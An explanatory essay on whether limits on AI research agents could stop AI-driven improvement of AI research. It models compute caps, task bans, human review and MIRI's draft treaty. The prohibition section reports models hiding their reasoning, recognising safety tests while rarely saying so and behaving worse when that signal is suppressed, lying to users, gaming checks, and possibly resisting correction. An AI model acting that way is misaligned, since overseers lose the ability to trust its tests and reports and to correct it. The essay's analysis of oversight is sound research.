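# Could limits on AI research agents stop AI from improving AI research, and would the limits last?

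## How AI systems help to build better AI researchers

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of AI research, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI systems, now use such agents to make their next systems. A later system that an agent helps to design, train or equip is called its successor. If the successor is a better research agent, the company can use it to help build the system after that. This research feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in the industry.

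The argument that AI could build better AI dates from 1966, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine". Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't establish how long each round of design would take, or whether each would be harder than the last.

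Good started from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, but companies have started with agents that beat people at some research tasks, fail at others and take over the work piece by piece. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea its current form. The large group behind it includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This would need a feedback loop in which better AI systems add to effective research labour, and that labour produces better AI systems. Effective research labour is the total amount of useful research work that people and AI systems do, allowing for their number, speed and skill.

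### How one agent strengthens the next

AI systems help most plainly by improving the code that trains models. Each time Anthropic releases a version of its model Claude, its staff ask the model to make a program that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a gain in real training, because the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was; the comparison between models is more informative. Agents also troubleshoot real training. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced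 the fault to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would have taken a person two to three days. Gains like these let a company run more experiments, or train a stronger model, with the same compute (the computing hardware that trains AI systems, runs them and tests research ideas).

AI systems can also help by producing training material. Developers long relied on internet text and expert demonstrations, but Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this shortage by having the model attempt problems and learn from whether it succeeds. This requires a training environment, which is a set of tasks with an automatic check for success. An agent that writes good tasks and checks directly improves its successor's training.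 The method suits AI research well because an agent can change some code, measure the effect and keep what works. In biology, by contrast, the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

AI agents could also speed up AI research by reducing the compute needed to run a model, which would let a developer run more agents. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier developers employ thousands. The estimate assumes expert-level agents that need no more compute than today's systems, and such agents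 do not yet exist. The number of researchers may also be the wrong measure, because many mediocre researchers may not match one brilliant one. Still, if an agent found a way to run its successor on half the compute, the company could immediately run twice as many copies on the same hardware.

Developers can also improve a model without retraining it, by building better tools around it. This software, called scaffolding, lets a model run code, use other programs and hand work to other agents. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Such tools take effect immediately, whereas a large training run can take three months or more.

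Research judgement, the sense of which problem to attack and which result to trust, is the hardest route to assess. In Anthropic's most striking demonstration, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using some 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, they had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

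A smaller test compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers during research sessions. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments when one of their researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But these cases were selected because the human choice was weak. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the model did better only about 20% of the time. So the models are useful as a second opinion when a researcher is about to make a mistake, but this is a much smaller role than choosing a laboratory's direction.

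All of these routes work through software, and they are quick because a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. Improving hardware takes longer. AI already helps engineers design chips, and better chips mean more compute for training and running agents, but Chan and colleagues note that the gains usually have to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. AI-driven robotics might eventually shorten those cycles.

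The successor may also come from a different company. Methods spread through publications, staff who change jobs and models that anyone can download, which trail the best closed models by about four months, according to one estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic is concerned enough about this to withhold data. When outside researchers studied its pace of development in the autumn of 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy redactions to their report, partly by arguing that the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

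### Faster research, accelerating progress and a loop without people

Discussions of recursive self-improvement often conflate three different claims, and companies use the term in different ways. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some companies apply it to any contribution by AI to improving models, while others apply it only to AI that does the job fully autonomously. Under the looser definition, recursive self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

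Suppose AI agents raise the number of improvements a company makes each year from ten to twenty. AI has sped up the company's research, but if the number stays at twenty, progress is steady. Progress accelerates only if the number keeps rising, to forty and then eighty. Whether people still take part is a separate question. The number could rise steeply while people still set the direction of the research. It could also fall after a company removes the last human from its research, if new improvements become harder to find faster than the agents get better at finding them. Economists express that balance as the returns to research effort.

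Progress can accelerate for reasons other than research agents. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that the research group compiles from many benchmarks, and finds that the score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Agents can hardly have been the main cause, because Claude was then writing at most a low single-digit percentage of the code at Anthropic.

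Faster staff also don't necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated at the time that AI would have to raise productivity by roughly ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that conversion in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. The disagreement matters because nearly all the published figures measure work rather than progress, which is the main concern.

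### How far automation has gone

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June the agents' total had been below the humans'. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which is a poor measure of what the agent achieved. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether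 to scale up a system.

Anthropic followed with its own index on 17 September, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

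That rise is remarkably fast, but both companies measured it themselves, using records that outsiders cannot inspect. They also have commercial reasons to look advanced and political reasons to look candid. Much of the data depends on judgement, since staff have to guess how they would have done without AI, and Anthropic used Claude to decide which of Claude's coding sessions had succeeded. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, given the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration well before full automation.

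METR published better evidence in November, from a longer investigation inside Anthropic with access to unreleased benchmark scores, training data and about 15 interviews. According to the report, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought more than half of the acceleration was likely due to AI doing research and development, mostly by assisting people. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

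That replaces the company's spring view that AI was nowhere near doubling its pace, but it does not quite establish that AI has done so. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for somewhat more than half of the increase, AI alone would have lifted it to between 1.5 and 2. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a full doubling from AI, but called them hard to interpret. A year is also a short time in which to judge whether a doubling is sustained, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. Anyone who saw only the public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no change in the underlying rate. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own systems inside the company, therefore hides part of the loop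 from outsiders.

People disagree about what to do about the loop. A prohibition would ban some kind of AI research or development outright until the rule is lifted. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that automating AI research is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Pacing would let automated research continue but limit how fast it may advance, and the limits would tighten or loosen under stated conditions. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the means for this now. Others would impose no special limits, and they can cite OpenAI's argument that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The most pessimistic view is that any limit will fail because competitors will cheat and verification will not catch them. Verification means the methods outsiders use to check that a developer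 or state is keeping to a limit. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, but concedes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

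## Which limits would break the loop

A limit breaks the research feedback loop if AI progress can then speed up only by adding people or hardware. A weaker limit slows the loop, so the acceleration still happens, but later. Intuition is a poor guide to which limits break the loop. On the usual assumptions, for instance, a cap on the chips that agents may use leaves it intact, even though such a cap sounds severe.

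Most attempts to work this out borrow a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a developer in 2025 can match a 2024 model with a third of the training compute, A has tripled. Let L be effective research labour. Then:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

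The growth rate is the proportion by which A rises each year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour raises the growth rate by only about 40%, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same workforce produces half the growth rate once A has doubled. Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research effort.

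### Four versions of the loop

When a company has handed all its research to agents and faces no limit, L rises in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same hardware run proportionally more agents. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. Chan and colleagues, who derive the condition this way, add that it also holds if the improvements make agents smarter rather than more efficient to run, provided that effective labour still rises in proportion to A. They call that assumption potentially questionable.

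Now suppose a rule forbids the company to use its improved models for research. It can keep the agents it has, but L no longer grows with A. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(−β), which falls as A rises. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Most industries have worked this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-larger research effort.

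A cap on the compute that runs agents has a different effect. Call the permitted compute K. Each unit of it still yields more labour as the software improves, so L equals K × A, and:

growth rate of A = c × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

The cap only adds a constant multiplier to the equation. The exponent on A, which determines whether progress accelerates, is the same as with no limit. With a smaller K, progress follows the same course over a longer time. Ord (2026) derives the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but uses r for 1 + λ − β. His r is a different quantity from the ratio λ/β, but both cross 1 at the same point.

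Finally, take a company that still needs something its agents cannot supply. Let H be its number of human researchers, and suppose that people and agents combine like this:

L = H^(1−α) × (K × A)^α

Here α (alpha) is the percentage by which effective research labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%. If H and K stay fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλ−β). Progress accelerates only if αλ is larger than β, or equivalently if α is larger than 1/r. H could also stand for a capped supply of compute for experiments, since a lack of compute to test ideas would hold agents up in much the same way as waiting for a human decision.

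### How high the returns are

Nobody knows r well. The most useful estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of papers published each year in three fields of AI as a measure of research input, and compared it with how fast software in each field became more efficient. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide. For language models, which have the highest central estimate, the range is 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the ranges extend below 1, in one case down to 0.38.

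Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Paper counts miss ideas that one field borrows from another. For example, language models rely on a design feature called residual connections, which owes a lot to computer vision. Hardware also grew quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some gains attributed to software may have been possible only with the extra compute. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, and including these would raise r. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier work on software and found that returns might be high enough for runaway growth, "but the evidence is not conclusive". In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at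 about 60%. They also guess that software could become at least a million times more efficient before it reached its effective limits, so a loop with r above 1 might improve software a great deal before it stopped.

For progress to accelerate, α must exceed 1 divided by r. Ho and Whitfill do not give this threshold, but their central estimates of r, 1.2 and 1.9, imply thresholds of 0.83 and 0.53. Their estimates have wide ranges, so the threshold is uncertain too. If r were 3.2, an α of about 0.31 would be enough, and if r were 1 or less, no degree of automation would be.

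α measures how responsive research is to agents' work, which is different from the share of research tasks that agents can do. Agents might do nine-tenths of the tasks and still have an α far below 0.9, if everything they produce has to wait for the remaining tenth. Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of its research work therefore can't be compared with the threshold. The share of the research budget spent on agents would be a better guide. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the responsiveness of research to any input equals that input's share of the budget. So α would be roughly the share spent on running agents, as long as the company chooses freely and no limit distorts its spending. They found no public data on that share, but they did find a sign that it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research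 compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The answer also depends on how r is defined. In the main text of their article, Ho and Whitfill illustrate r by what happens to software when the number of researchers doubles, but their technical appendix defines it as the return on all research input, labour and experimental compute together. If a developer automates the labour while its experimental compute stays fixed, only part of that input grows. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of compute at about two-thirds, based on how OpenAI divides its research spending. That leaves an α of about one-third for labour, well short of 0.53. Multiplying r by that third lowers it from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress fades even if agents do all the work.

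Chan and colleagues treat the same estimates as returns to labour alone, with compute roughly constant. They conclude that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. The appendix supports the lower reading, unless agents can replace experiments more easily than Ho and Whitfill assume. Ho and Whitfill also tried using growth in OpenAI's staff and compute instead of paper counts. Those inputs imply an r of about 0.96, even before correcting for fixed compute. The case for a loop that accelerates through software alone is therefore weaker than the range of 1.2 to 1.9 suggests, but still plausible.

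The table below shows how the limits differ in effect if r is above 1. It uses Chan and colleagues' averages across the three fields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and their starting point of 4.5 months for the first doubling of A. The rows with limits are calculated from the same figures. With these exponents, r is about 1.39, so the threshold for α is 0.72.

| Months for each doubling of A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
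|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Half the compute for agents | 11.9 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| An essential fixed input, α = 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| An essential fixed input, α = 1/3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Improved models barred from research | 4.5 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 36.8 | 74.0 |

Four doublings take about 33 months if the agents' compute is halved, and about 35 if an essential input limits progress with α at one-third. But the next doubling takes four months with halved compute and twenty with the essential input.

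The exact numbers of months are not very reliable. An average λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They think the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent. With a smaller λ, halving the compute would slow research less than the table shows.

These cases also assume that agents are already good enough to replace researchers. For the present, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research about 15% more productive. A point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and get about 9% a point. They think fourfold is too high, so the true figure is probably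 lower. On this rough estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and a limit imposed now would keep it below the threshold. They expect the gain per point to rise as agents improve.

### Limits on what agents may do

A rule might bar agents from particular research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar case in which AI helps to improve only one of two algorithms that training requires. Suppose agents may improve only a part that accounts for half the cost of training. Even if they cut the cost of that part to zero, training would still cost half as much as before. Efficiency could double and then stall until people improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

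Barring tasks can break the loop, but only if the barred work is essential and agents can't get round the ban. A rule against agents designing new model architectures would merely redirect them if they could get the same gains from better training data. The room left for improvement in a task also matters. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If kernels already achieve 50% of the possible efficiency, agents can at most double their efficiency, so letting agents work on kernels alone would be fairly safe. The researchers also expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with architectures. If that is right, barring architecture work would have little effect today and much more once agents became good at it.

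Another approach is to train models that lack AI research skill. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy, though they acknowledge that this clean division is a strong simplification. Only the narrow capabilities appear in their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms. In principle, a company could therefore sell an excellent medical or legal assistant that did nothing to speed up its research. But the skills overlap, because AI research consists largely of coding, mathematics and the analysis of experiments, all of which customers want. The rule would also have to cover internal models, since the loop would continue if a company removed the skill from its products but kept a version with the skill for its own staff.

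Even a model with no research skill can contribute to AI progress by making money. Developers can spend the revenue from their products on more compute, then use it to train better products that bring in more revenue. This loop is slower than the software loop because it depends on chip factories and data centres, but Cunningham and colleagues show that it could sustain an acceleration by itself if it were strong enough. None of the limits on research agents would break it.

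The most direct limit is a rule, in law or by agreement, that no successor may work as an AI researcher. This removes the link on which the loop depends. The model assumes that labour stays fixed in this case, but a company could add labour without using better AI, by hiring more people or running its old agents on more hardware. If labour grows at a steady rate, the equation gives steady progress at r times that rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With r at 1, a company that expanded its old agents at that pace would improve its software about 3.3-fold a year, which is no slower than the recent norm. The rule would then have broken the loop, because growth would depend on a supply of new chips, but it would not have slowed progress.

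A more serious gap is that the old agents could look for ways to run themselves with less compute. Each time they succeeded, the company could run more of them on the same chips, and labour would again grow as the software improved. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit the total work the old agents do as well as freeze the model. It would also have to define research broadly, because a successor that only writes training tasks, generates data or reviews code still helps build the next system.

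### Limits on how much agents do, and how fast

A cap on agents' compute slows the loop but doesn't change the exponent. A cap on their number stops the workforce from multiplying, but each agent can still get better. Either cap could break the loop if it tightened as the software improved, so that effective labour stayed steady. A compute cap, for example, would have to halve each time A doubled. The regulator would then need a trustworthy measure of how much an agent's work is worth, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear, even in theory, how to weigh gains in capability against gains in efficiency.

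A cap on experiments looks more promising because it limits an input that agents may not be able to replace. Ho and Whitfill show that if labour and experimental compute are both strictly necessary, research input eventually grows only as fast as experimental compute, however many agents there are. A fixed cap would then break the loop whatever the value of r. If compute is important but not strictly necessary, with the weight of two-thirds that they estimate, the cap still breaks the loop at their central values.

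A developer may still find ways to get more results from the same hardware. Chan and colleagues mention better extrapolation from small experiments, software that reduces the compute each experiment needs, and kinds of research that need less compute. The available evidence supports opposite conclusions about how far labour can replace experiments, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Even if the loop is broken, the pace of progress can make one very large jump. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses one formula for the bottleneck under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, enough to fit a year of progress at today's pace into 12 days.

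Human approval can mean two different things. If people must approve each new generation before the company may use it for research, the rule sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Taken literally, the equation with r above 1 sends A to infinity by a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone expects this, but it marks the most explosive kind of growth, and he shows that it is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. A compulsory three-month review would therefore prevent it, but progress could still accelerate because each step could be bigger than the last. If successive generations were 2, 4 and then 16 times as capable as the ones before them, progress would be faster than exponential even with every review taking place on schedule. The company could also keep improving an approved model between reviews, through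 further training or better tools, unless the rule counted those changes as a new generation.

If people must instead approve each experiment or code change, the research depends on human attention, which agents cannot multiply. This could break the loop, but only as long as reviewers actually check the work. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that, so in practice they would have to read summaries written by other AI systems. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first few rounds of work have turned out well.

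*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model that includes the fraction of the agents' potential gains that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system. A slow and sceptical review lowers this fraction, but an efficient one can leave it high even if many people take part. The presence of human reviewers is therefore weak evidence that the loop is broken. The amount of work they delay or reject would be more informative.

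A maximum capability gain per period limits the outcome directly. Both Ord and Chan and colleagues list limits of this kind among the options. Its great advantage is that it applies wherever the gain comes from, including hardware, revenue and routes that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. It also prevents acceleration for as long as it holds. But it leaves the loop in place. On the averages used in the table, every doubling of A raises by 31% the growth rate that the developer could reach without the limit. After nine doublings at the permitted pace, that potential rate would be more than ten times what it was at the start, and the developer could reach it as soon as the limit was lifted.

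The way progress is measured leaves another gap. A company could save up untried methods and use them all when the next period opened. It might also improve the narrow skills that AI research needs while its score on a broad index barely moved. Burtsev's results suggest another reason to apply such a limit before acceleration is visible. In his model, gains amplify slowly at first, so a loop can pass the point where amplification starts while progress still looks ordinary.

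### Loops that run between companies

The loop described so far runs inside one company, but companies also learn from each other. Burtsev gives each company a reproduction number, which is how much later gain in research ability each unit of gain produces, after accounting for research getting harder. Gains grow from one round to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. He then adds the gains that pass between companies.

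Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gains 0.25 of a unit from every unit gained by each of the other two. Each company's loop would fade on its own, but if all three gain one unit, each then gains another 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1 units, so the group's loop sustains itself. These numbers are only an illustration, but Burtsev proves, for a simplified version of his model without delays, that shared improvements can make a group of developers self-amplifying even when every one of them is below the threshold.

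A rule that held each company's own number below 1 would therefore not be enough. Burtsev also simulates the effect of sharing. In one scenario, three secretive laboratories run strong internal loops. In the other, three laboratories with weaker internal loops and 20% less research effort share freely. The secretive group takes about 6.1 years to go from an assumed threshold for human-level AI to one for superintelligence, and the open group takes about 2.8. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the years are not forecasts.

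Limits on sharing results would at least partly close the routes between companies. Companies could stop publishing methods, but would find it harder to stop employees from taking ideas to new jobs. A company whose own number is above 1 would lose little. In Burtsev's secretive scenario, the gap between the laboratories gradually widens as the leader's advantage builds up, so a limit on sharing alone could slow the industry while helping its leader get further ahead.

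Jeremy Howard (2026), an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, proposed that the developer with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else should have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. He also argued that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power, and he accused Anthropic of doing the reverse by keeping its best model for its own research while hindering others.

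The claim about power is plausible, since no company could use its own best model to extend its lead. But the claim about the frontier does not follow, because the leader could still improve its model more slowly with its staff and older agents. More importantly, its rivals would have the best research agent in the world, and if one of them used it to build a better model, the frontier would move. The rule would then bar the new leader from using its own model and give the old leader access to that model, so the two could keep overtaking each other.

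In Burtsev's model, this relay could even accelerate. Howard's rule removes the leader's internal loop but strengthens the transfer between companies. If each unit of gain at one company produced 1.2 units at the other, two companies taking turns would sustain the loop with no internal feedback. The relay might still be slow, because a rival needs the compute and staff to train a frontier model, and every change of leader would take at least a full development cycle. Howard offered the rule as a test for companies that say they want a slowdown. He does not want one and would rather open up recursive self-improvement to everyone. The frontier would stop only if the leader halted its own frontier work and everyone with access to its model agreed not to build a better one.

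## The case for prohibiting the loop

Several of the limits described so far would break the loop in theory, but developers could get around them. People who favour a prohibition conclude that governments should forbid AI-driven improvement of AI research outright until someone can show that it is safe. Some of them would also stop human researchers from building more capable general systems, because they expect such systems to be dangerous whoever builds them.

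The underlying worry is common among researchers, though most of them may not want a ban. Lermen cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

### Why stop rather than slow down

The argument starts with the difficulty of overseeing the agents. People could read only a tiny share of what thousands of agents write. Lermen projects that by 2030, if computing capacity keeps growing at its present rate, a thousand full-time readers would get through less than a millionth of it. People would therefore depend on AI monitors to read the agents' reasoning and flag anything suspicious. But models do not always write down the reasoning they use, and some researchers are training models to reason in a form that people cannot read. An agent looking for efficiency gains might train its successor this way.

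Safety tests are also less informative than they look. Lermen reports that Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during testing and found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model had recognised a test. The model mentioned this in only about 1% of transcripts, and it behaved somewhat worse when Anthropic suppressed the internal signal.

A fault that people miss may then pass to the next system. Agents increasingly write the training tasks and the checks that score them, and a successor learns whatever those checks reward. An agent that tends to satisfy checks without doing the work may write checks that let its successor do the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that current models already exploit unintended solutions and lie to users, despite their developers'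 best efforts. Developers cannot simply edit out such a habit, because it is spread across billions of numerical settings that nobody fully understands. The successor may not inherit the fault, since people could write some of the checks themselves and might catch it in testing, but they will have fewer chances to do either as they hand over more of the work.

Engineers usually find and correct hidden faults once a system is in use, which takes time. In the earlier illustration with r above 1 and no limits, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the fifth takes 1.5. A three-month safety investigation would finish before the first doubling did. At the pace of the fifth, quality would double twice during the investigation, leaving its findings out of date. Lermen also expects agents to speed up capability research more than alignment research, the work of making AI systems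 reliably do what people intend. An agent can check whether a coding score has risen, but there is no comparable score for honesty or for not seeking power. If alignment failed in a system far more capable than people, the system might resist correction, and developers could not count on retraining it or going back to an older model.

The claim about time is the easiest to doubt. If r is below 1, as one reading of the available estimates implies, progress gradually slows and people have longer to react. Supporters of a ban answer that uncertainty is a reason to stop early. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

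Uncertainty also favors a bright line over a sliding limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. They therefore limit the amount of computation, which inspectors can measure, and note that numerical caps in treaties prevent disputes about interpretation. A sliding limit would need a new decision each time a company claimed that its latest system was safe enough to go faster. Each time, the company would know more than the regulator and have a great deal of money at stake.

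The case for prohibition doesn't require certainty that the loop would end badly. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, given how strictly governments treat far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

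### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for a prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues there published a full draft of an international agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence. The draft defines this as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to stop progress earlier, before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research.

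The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The authors think nothing smaller would work. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else reached the same point.

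The limits on training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors; only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

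These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the draft would allow. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 operations in training. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them heavily. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take around a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a training run of 10^24 operations would take them about two years.

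The draft also restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build, on methods for training across scattered sites that could escape monitoring, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would still be allowed as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

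These restrictions apply to people as well as agents, so they block the loop more completely than a rule about what successors may do. They would also stop old agents from making themselves cheaper to run, because Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover better algorithms for running models.

A technical body under the Executive Council would decide what counts as restricted. Its research division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" research. It could redraw the boundary as the technology changed, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change the training thresholds or the research boundary immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

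Under the veto, neither the United States nor China could relax the ban alone, which protects it if one government changes its mind. The drawback is that either country could also let an emergency tightening lapse, and a fixed threshold becomes weaker each year as training methods improve.

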